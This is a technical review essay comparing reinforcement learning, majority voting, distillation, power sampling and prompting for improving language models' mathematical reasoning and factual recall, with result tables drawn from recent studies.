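Training does not always narrow coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared coverage at up to 1,024 samples. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues consider this consistent with ProRL, a 2025 study that reported broader coverage after prolonged training. They think large gains mostly occur where coverage was low to begin with.

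They also had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by method, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those methods may not be new, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing methods is enough to widen or narrow coverage at a given number of samples.

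The training objective matters too. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability p. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues introduce MaxRL, which approximately maximises the average of log p instead. This logarithm has a useful expansion:

```
log p = −Σ_{k≥1} (1−p)^k / k
```

Since (1−p)^k is one minus pass@k, the objective rewards improvement in pass@k for every k, up to a limit set by the number of training samples per question. MaxRL therefore puts more weight on hard questions. If one sample in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of about 3.9 and MaxRL a weight of 15. If half the group is correct, both give each correct sample a weight of 1.

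MaxRL improved coverage over the base model in seven of eight comparisons, which paired each of two Qwen3 base models with four mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2025, with 4,096 samples per question, the 4-billion-parameter base model and its GRPO version each solved 23 of the 30 questions, while the MaxRL version solved 27.

Three of those 27 were questions that neither of the other models solved, which Tajwar and colleagues see as a sign of new ability. But the MaxRL model solved them only 15 times in 12,288 samples. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would give about 12 correct answers in as many samples. The improvement across benchmarks is better evidence that RLVR does not have to narrow coverage.

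### Votes before and after training

Coverage matters little to someone who cannot check answers. They can use a majority vote from the original model, a single answer from the trained model, or a majority vote from the trained model. Three studies, including Kim and colleagues', report enough to compare these options. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 questions of AIME 2022 to 2025. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) started from instruction-tuned models and averaged accuracy over five tests of mathematics and logic.

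| Study, model and test | Votes | Before RLVR, one sample | Before RLVR, vote | After RLVR, one sample | After RLVR, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 256 | 60.6% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 80.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 256 | 54.9% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 79.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, AIME | 16 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 25.8% |
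| Williams and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, five tests | 160 | 28.9% | 51.3% | 36.2% | 51.6% |
| Williams and colleagues: Llama 3.1-8B, five tests | 160 | 29.2% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Majority voting with the original model beat a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning by 13 to 17 points in three rows and lost by 2 to 3 points in the other two. Voting can replace training to that extent, though it used up to 256 samples instead of one.

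With majority voting applied to both models, the trained one scores higher in the first three rows. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the clearest example of the flaw in the sharpening argument. Its pass@256 was 97.2% before training and 97.0% after, so RLVR did not enlarge the set of questions it could solve at all. Its majority-vote accuracy still rose 8.8 points, so the correct answer became the most common one on 44 more of the 500 questions. Taking more votes from the original model would not have produced this gain.

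Williams and colleagues found that Llama's majority-vote accuracy fell by 4.1 points after reinforcement learning, even though its single-answer accuracy rose by 9.7. On two larger Qwen2.5 models, majority-vote accuracy fell from 63.8% to 59.0% and from 69.5% to 67.8%. For a vote over many samples to get worse, a wrong answer must have become more common than the correct one on some questions. In all four models, majority-vote accuracy peaked within the first quarter of training and then declined by 1.4 to 7.0 points.

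Over the same period, errors became more correlated across samples, with Llama's correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.46. This correlation is calculated across all questions together, so it rises when the model gets more questions either almost always right or almost always wrong. Voting can do little to correct answers to questions the model almost always gets wrong.

The size of these losses is uncertain. Williams and colleagues repeated each training run only three times, and the result that fell to 59.0% had a standard deviation of 5.1 points between runs. Differences in setup could also explain the disagreement with Kim and colleagues. Williams and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, trained on 2,000 problems instead of 7,500, and included logic puzzles unlike the training problems in their tests. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

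They also limited the damage by dividing the training problems among several adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and letting the resulting models vote together. With the same total training and the same 160 votes, the combined vote beat the single fully trained adapter in all 16 comparisons. With 16 adapters, it came within 0.5 points of the original model's vote or exceeded it.

Tajwar and colleagues compared votes over thousands of samples from Qwen3-4B-Base and its two trained versions:

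| Test | Votes | Base model | After GRPO | After MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4,096 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,096 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 4,096 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 69.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Minerva | 2,048 | 18.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% |

With this many votes, accuracy should be close to the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. GRPO did not raise that share on the three hardest tests, but MaxRL raised it on all five. Each AIME difference is a single question, so the other rows are stronger evidence.

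The MATH-500 scores are surprisingly low. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, single samples from the same base model scored 71.1%, more than the vote over 2,048 samples here. Tajwar and colleagues may have extracted or matched answers more strictly, which could have split some votes. The comparison between columns is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

### What distillation adds

Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, so it can supply answers that neither voting nor RLVR would find among the model's own samples. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than the original at every k. Kim and colleagues found the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which had learned from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0% (21 questions), compared with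 56.7% (17 questions) for the original model. Doubling the original model's samples to 512 did not raise its score.

Kim and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of new knowledge from that of a better reasoning style. They distilled another copy of the model using only questions that the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but coverage at large k did not improve. The distilled model never solved seven of the 18 questions that the original had solved only one to four times. This resembles the effect of RLVR. They conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it brings in new knowledge.

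The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the second model had far less training as well as easier questions. It learned from at most 30,000 solutions, four for each of 7,500 questions. A fair test would give both models the same number of solutions.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply the sharpening idea in a method called power sampling. It draws whole texts with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the base model generates text x and α is greater than 1. The method needs no answer key, verifier or change to the parameters.

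Lowering the temperature also sharpens the model's distribution, but one token at a time, regardless of what can follow. In a slightly altered version of Karan and Du's example, one possible text begins with A and has a probability of 40%. Three others begin with B and have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 10%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each whole text, which gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.135, so A is more likely. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the total for each first token, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.60² = 0.36 for B, so B is more likely.

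Power sampling also differs from voting because it sharpens the distribution over whole texts, not over final answers. In the earlier example, one text with a probability of 10% ends in "12" and thirty texts with a probability of 2% each end in "15", so a vote returns 15. With α = 4, power sampling gives 12 about 21 times the weight of 15, because the single most probable text ends in 12. Power sampling can therefore find the right answer when a vote favors a wrong answer reached through many individually unlikely texts, but it can also return a wrong answer when the vote was right.

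Nobody can compute the weights of all possible texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant:

1. Extend the text by a block of tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the probabilities of the new and old versions, and accept or reject the new one.
4. Repeat the rewriting a fixed number of times, then move on to the next block.

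If the untrained model writes the new version by ordinary sampling, the acceptance probability simplifies to

```
min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α−1))
```

With α = 4, the algorithm always accepts a more probable version and accepts a version half as probable one time in eight. Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on some tasks outside mathematics, such as the programming test HumanEval. Unlike RLVR, power sampling did not reduce coverage.

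Zhang and colleagues tested the method on harder questions, with α = 4, 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block. The table shows the accuracy of single answers:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
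| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered less than a fifth of the gain from RLVR for both models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling or clearly beat greedy decoding.

This may be partly because repetitive text is highly probable. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. All responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so the results may not hold for other settings.

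Voting also used computation better in this test. Each rewrite in power sampling replaces half of the text so far on average, so producing a text that fills all 16 blocks requires generating over 40 times its length. Power sampling with Qwen3-4B averaged 11.7% over AIME 2024 and 2025, while a vote over 16 ordinary samples scored 21.7%. Later variants try to reduce the computation needed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, and cites another method that approximates the same distribution without repeated rewriting.

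### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much help the base model needs to match the trained one. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR-trained version on the same text as it was generated. Where the two models had the same first choice for the next token, the researchers sampled the token from the base model. Where the first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice.

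Accuracy on the 120 AIME questions rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). A vote over 16 of these mixed responses scored 24.2% on average, compared with 25.8% for the trained model and 16.7% for the base model.

The first word accounts for a surprisingly large share of the gain. The trained model typically begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2% on its own. Most of the remaining gain depended on the trained model's particular choices. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

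The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

The intervention was larger than the 4% figure suggests. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed tokens. Each borrowed token affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The experiment shows that the base model can write most of a good solution when something else steers it, but not that it would often find the solution alone.

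Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety than training did. With 256 samples per question, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the AIME questions, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The method helps locate the effect of training, but it doesn't remove the need for training because it uses the trained model at every step.

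### What each method costs

Voting costs extra on every question, while training has a large cost once. If training generates T samples and a vote uses n samples where the trained model would use one, the vote becomes the more expensive option after about

```
T / (n − 1) questions
```

Williams and colleagues generated 16,000 samples in training and used 160 per vote, so voting uses more samples than training did after about 100 questions. Each training run by Tajwar and colleagues generated about 4.1 million samples, from 1,000 steps with 256 questions per step and 16 samples per question. Training on that scale uses fewer samples overall than 16-sample votes only after about 270,000 questions.

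These estimates count generated samples and treat them as equally long. Updating the parameters during training takes additional compute, and a trained model may write longer responses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the trained model's AIME responses were twice as long as the base model's, so each took about as much compute as two of the base model's votes.

Unlike voting, training also requires access to the model's parameters and questions with checkable answers, although some methods base the reward on the model's own majority vote instead. Training on one subject can affect performance on others. After the same mathematics training, the performance of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and programming.

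In return, training can make a different answer the most probable one, including on questions of fact. On those questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that voting over up to 64 samples did not reproduce the gain from training. A developer who plans to use voting with a trained model should measure voting accuracy during training. In Williams and colleagues' runs, the final version was more accurate than an earlier one on single samples but less accurate under voting.

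## Voting, step-by-step prompting and reinforcement learning on factual questions

Unlike most mathematics questions, a question such as where a band played its first concert requires no calculation. If a model answers it wrongly, it either never stored the fact in training or failed to retrieve it. Voting, prompting and RLVR can help only in the second case, so their potential depends on how often models fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

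### Encoded facts and recalled facts

To separate the two cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two entities, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first concert. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the article ("Where did Oasis first play?"), and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first ("Which famous band first played at the Boardwalk?").

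The researchers sampled eight answers to each question, and a second model graded them. A model passes a question if

```
correct / (correct + incorrect) > 1/2
```

where answers too vague to grade count as neither. They then defined two properties of a fact:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that begin with the original article, cut off just before the fact. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about what is missing. The model has to respond without thinking first, so that it can't work the answer out.
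- A model recalls an encoded fact if it passes all four questions that come without the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a different wording. The researchers ran these questions with thinking off and again with thinking on.

An answer that makes up more than half of the samples wins any vote, so voting would rarely change the result on a fact that meets the pass mark for recall. On a fact that doesn't meet it, the correct answer makes up at most half of the graded samples for at least one wording. It could still win a vote on that wording, but only if the wrong answers are split among different alternatives.

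### How often models fail to recall what they encode

The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has encoded and only occasionally lets it infer others.

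Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but all four to count as recalling it. If it had an independent 92% chance of passing each task, it would encode 99% of the facts but recall only 72%, even though every task was equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. The definitions also cannot explain the whole gap, because Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded even when tested on direct questions alone.

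Rare facts were also much harder to recall than popular ones, though almost as likely to be encoded in the model. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

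Smaller models lack more of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors were failures of recall. Changing how a small model is sampled or prompted is therefore unlikely to recover most of what it gets wrong on these questions.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking made the answers to a question more consistently correct, not more varied. This is encouraging for voting, because more varied answers raise coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct, without necessarily helping the correct answer win the vote.

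### Answers a model recognises but almost never gives

Models may store some facts that they would not produce in any realistic number of samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 direct answers to each.

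They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes a question with a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. The probe learned from other questions. For each test question, they measured knowledge as

```
K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)
```

The probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3.

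On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the candidates and scored them again. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. On 7.2% of all questions, this happened and the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts the model knows perfectly, but the test compares the correct answer only with wrong answers that the model sampled. A wrong answer it never sampled might score higher than the correct one. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model holds some information about the answer, but weaker evidence that it could pick the answer out of all possible names.

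### Why a vote over direct answers gains little

The same 1,000 samples show how much voting can recover. These are average accuracies for the three models:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sampled answer the probe scores highest | 23.7% |
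| The same, with the correct answer always among the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

Voting beat a random sample by 8.7 points but greedy decoding by only 0.8. A direct answer is a name or date only a few tokens long, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, usually produces the most probable answer. A vote over many samples returns that answer too. Voting can improve more on greedy decoding in mathematics, where many different chains of thought can end in the same number.

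One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so more votes only make "BMW" more certain to win. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first.

The 22-point difference between the vote and perfect selection is partly due to luck. A thousand guesses at a record label will sometimes include the right one, and the researchers note that guessing may explain many of the correct answers their probe failed to pick.

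### What reinforcement learning adds to recall

RLVR can change which answer is most probable. *Beyond Reasoning* tested whether it does so for facts, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to give a short answer without reasoning. During training, they sampled five answers per question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded the ones it judged correct.

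A model could do well on such a test by memorising the answers it saw in training. To prevent this, the researchers compared similar training and test questions and removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. This removed about 300 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. Any improvement on the remaining questions can't come from learning their answers during RLVR.

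They compared RLVR with three other kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the reference answer to its own most frequent wrong answer. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly samples answers and trains the model on the correct ones, without using the wrong ones. The table averages the published results over the three models:

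| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| RLVR | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

The largest single gain was Llama's on Natural Questions, from 30.15% to 46.39%. RLVR's advantage over the other methods was much smaller on PopQA, where supervised fine-tuning gained about four-fifths as much.

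The researchers also tried two test-time methods on the untrained models. Voting over 32 direct answers helped only marginally, and going from 8 to 64 votes made no meaningful difference. Step-by-step prompting helped more, but its effect varied between models and benchmarks, and it helped much less than RLVR.

RLVR also improved results with a larger model and a different algorithm. On Natural Questions, it raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 34.6% to 49.6%. The trained 7B Qwen model scored 34.1%, almost as high as the untrained 72B model. Replacing GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, gave similar results.

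### Which wrong answers training corrects

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took the Natural Questions on which greedy decoding had failed before training. They counted how often the correct answer appeared in 128 samples from the untrained model, and then checked whether the trained model answered correctly:

| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Questions answered correctly after training |
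|---|---|
| None | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Voting could have corrected most of the answers in the last row without RLVR, because the correct answer made up more than half of the samples. In the middle row, the correct answer made up only 7% to 13% of the samples, so it would normally lose a vote to a more common wrong answer. RLVR still made it the model's first choice about half of the time.

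The top row does not prove that training uncovered facts the model could never have produced before. A correct answer with a 0.5% probability per sample has a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. Some of these corrections may also be lucky guesses by a model that has learned what kind of answer a question calls for.

The pass@k results also suggest that RLVR mostly reduces the number of samples a model needs to reach answers it could already produce. With one or two samples, models trained with RLVR matched the results of models without it at 16 or 32. The trained models stayed ahead up to 64 samples, but the gap had narrowed substantially by 256.

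The questions that seemed hardest were the most useful for training. The researchers sorted the training questions by how often the untrained model got them right and trained on equal-sized subsets. Training only on questions the model never got right in 128 samples produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for questions it got right more than half of the time.

That is surprising, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of five wrong answers. But training drew about 40 samples per question over eight passes through the data. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 samples, and each success makes later ones more likely. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily.

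No method helped on SimpleQA. The researchers suggest that correct answers were too rare to provide a reward. This can't be the only reason, because models trained on the other benchmarks, where rewards were common, did not consistently improve on SimpleQA either. Models of this size may not have stored many of the facts it tests, as with the small Gemma models in Calderon and colleagues' study.

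### How much of the gain is better phrasing

A trained model can score higher without recalling more, if it learns to put its answers in a form that the grader accepts. *Beyond Reasoning* contains data that make it possible to estimate this effect, although its researchers used them for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether the models had learned to fool the judge, so people labelled 100 answers from before RLVR and 100 from after it:

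| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 |
| Correct according to the judge | 45 | 59 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 0 | 0 |

The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 20% of the correct answers before training and only 8% afterwards. The score therefore rose by 14 points in this sample, while the number of correct answers rose by 8.

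These answers came from Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where average accuracy rose from 41.1% to 52.6% according to the judge. Correcting for answers the judge wrongly rejected changes these figures to about 51% and 57%. By this rough estimate, about half of the 11.5-point gain comes from better recall and the rest from answers that are easier to grade. With only 100 answers at each stage, even the difference in wrongful rejection rates could be due to chance.

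This may also affect the questions the untrained model seemed never to get right. If the judge rejected the model's usual wording of a correct answer, a question could show no correct samples out of 128 even though the model knew the answer.

Another experiment replaced the judge with a program that rewarded only exact matches with a reference answer. Accuracy on Natural Questions then rose by only 1.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 with the judge. The researchers attribute this to exact matching rejecting many correct answers, which makes rewards too rare. If the models had only needed to learn the wording of the reference answers, exact matching should have taught them that, so the small gain is some evidence that the larger gain with the judge didn't come entirely from phrasing. The experiment doesn't show how much did, because the judge also rewards the wording it is most likely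 to accept.

Ma and Hewitt (2026) show the two effects more clearly in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and scored its answers in two ways. The first required an exact match. In the second, another model extracted the answer from the response, and a program checked whether the extracted answer contained a reference answer, which removes much of the effect of format.

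| Benchmark | Exact match, before and after | Extracted answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the gain was 27.1 points by exact match but 9.9 points for extracted answers, so nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answer. The remaining improvement is substantial, and improvements were also statistically significant on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which the model had not trained on, but not on SimpleQA.

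### The missing test: a vote over chains of thought

*Beyond Reasoning* concludes that test-time methods alone cannot replicate the benefits of RLVR, but its experiments support a narrower claim because they did not include self-consistency, which combines voting with step-by-step prompting. The vote used direct answers, and step-by-step prompting used a single chain of thought from greedy decoding.

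Combining voting with step-by-step prompting could matter, because each chain of thought may bring up different related facts and reach the answer by a different route. In mathematics, a vote over chains from the model before reinforcement learning beat a single answer from the model after it in three of five comparisons, so it would be risky to assume which would do better on factual questions.

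The vote may also have been at a disadvantage because different forms of a correct name were counted separately. The program counted answers together only if their text was identical after standardising, whereas the judge accepted different wordings of the same answer.

An early version of the missing test gave moderate gains. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models write a relevant passage from memory before answering. They sampled 20 passages, took one greedy answer from each and returned the most common. They reasoned that training data often repeat a fact in several places, so different passages can lead to the same answer. For instance, the date on which Queen Elizabeth II opened London Bridge could appear in an article about the bridge and in one about March 1973.

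The table shows exact-match accuracy, with "direct" meaning an answer without a passage. On HotpotQA, the researchers also tried a vote over 20 ordinary chains of thought:

| Model | Natural Questions, direct | Vote over passages | HotpotQA, direct | Vote over chains | Vote over passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 25.8% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 15.0% | 17.8% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.8% |
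| UL2, 20 billion | 10.2% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 19.0% |

Codex, a model trained on code, gained 4.4 points on Natural Questions, from 31.4% to 35.8%. These gains combine the effects of writing a passage and voting. They are larger than the 0.8 points that Gekhman and colleagues found for a vote over direct answers, and much smaller than the 13 to 16 points from RLVR. But the models, prompts and scoring differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

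More recent evidence is limited. Loo found almost no gain on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning raises coverage, but they did not report results for voting.

Their simulations suggest a filter that a vote could use to choose which chains to count. Using only chains that stated at least one relevant fact, true or not, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. This achieved more than half of the gain from keeping only chains with correct facts, without checking whether any fact was true.

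A fair test of RLVR against self-consistency would sample chains of thought from the model before RLVR, group equivalent answers before counting votes, and use the same grader for both methods. It should also test voting on the model after RLVR, since RLVR and voting may correct different errors.

### Why longer thinking stops helping

Another way to use computation is to let a single chain of thought run longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this on 14 reasoning models with three sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA. For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

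Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. They often could not finish their reasoning under the lowest limits. The first stretch of reasoning helps and further reasoning adds little, which is compatible with the benefits of thinking in the other studies because they mostly compared some thinking with none.

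Longer thinking also changed how willing models were to answer. Most had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points from the lowest to the highest thinking setting, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

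This is also a problem for voting. When reasoning leads the model to a wrong guess instead of "I don't know", the chain adds a vote for a wrong name. If several chains start from the same plausible guess, longer reasoning could turn uncertainty into agreement on a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limited gains. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can infer from general patterns. All the information a model without search has about such a fact is in its parameters, and further computation can't add any. In information theory, this is an instance of the data-processing inequality:

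```
I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; θ)
```

Here A is the correct answer, θ is the model's parameters, Y is whatever the model writes, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The inequality also holds for a majority vote over any number of samples.

The limit explains little about why current models fail, because it concerns facts that a model hasn't stored, and the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study had stored nearly all the facts in the test. The limit also applies to RLVR when the test facts are arbitrary and absent from the training questions, because rewards for other facts provide no information about them. RLVR still raised accuracy in *Beyond Reasoning*, so the models were some way below their limit before RLVR.

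### Prompting and training models to reason about facts

Reasoning models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and they may not use the same ability as well for recall. Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. The table compares extracted-answer accuracy on the factual questions and ordinary accuracy on MATH, without and with the instruction:

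| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

The instruction improved recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning models do their best reasoning by default in mathematics but not on factual questions. The claim about mathematics holds for only three of the models. GPT-5.2 made a statistically significant gain on MATH, larger than its gain on either factual test.

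The instruction has a much smaller effect than reasoning itself. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA, about 15 points lower than with its default reasoning.

Their training experiment let the model reason before answering, which *Beyond Reasoning* did not. The reward was 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a response that contained the correct answer along with other text, with a small penalty for the wrong format. Partial credit may be why this reward worked when the exact-match reward in *Beyond Reasoning* did little.

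Fine-tuning the model on its own chains of thought that led to correct answers raised extracted-answer accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 63.8%, compared with 70.0% for RLVR. Fine-tuning on correct samples also achieved only part of RLVR's gain when the model answered directly.

The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but did not look clearly better. When the trained model corrected an earlier error, it often named the right answer sooner instead of working through more related facts. Adding "think step-by-step" still helped after RLVR training.

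### What multiple choice changes

Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU are a poor guide to how well voting works on open factual questions, because in these exams the model only has to recognise the correct answer. Calderon and colleagues compared the two formats using the same facts. On open questions, 12 of the 13 models were worse at naming the first entity in a fact (the reverse question) than the second. When the models were given four options, the reverse questions were no harder for any of them and easier for nine.

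Listing answer options can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose a model asked an open question gives the correct name in 2% of its samples and one particular wrong name in 30%. A vote over many samples will almost never be right. If the same question lists four options, the model may choose the correct one 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The vote will then almost always be right, although the model has stored the same information.

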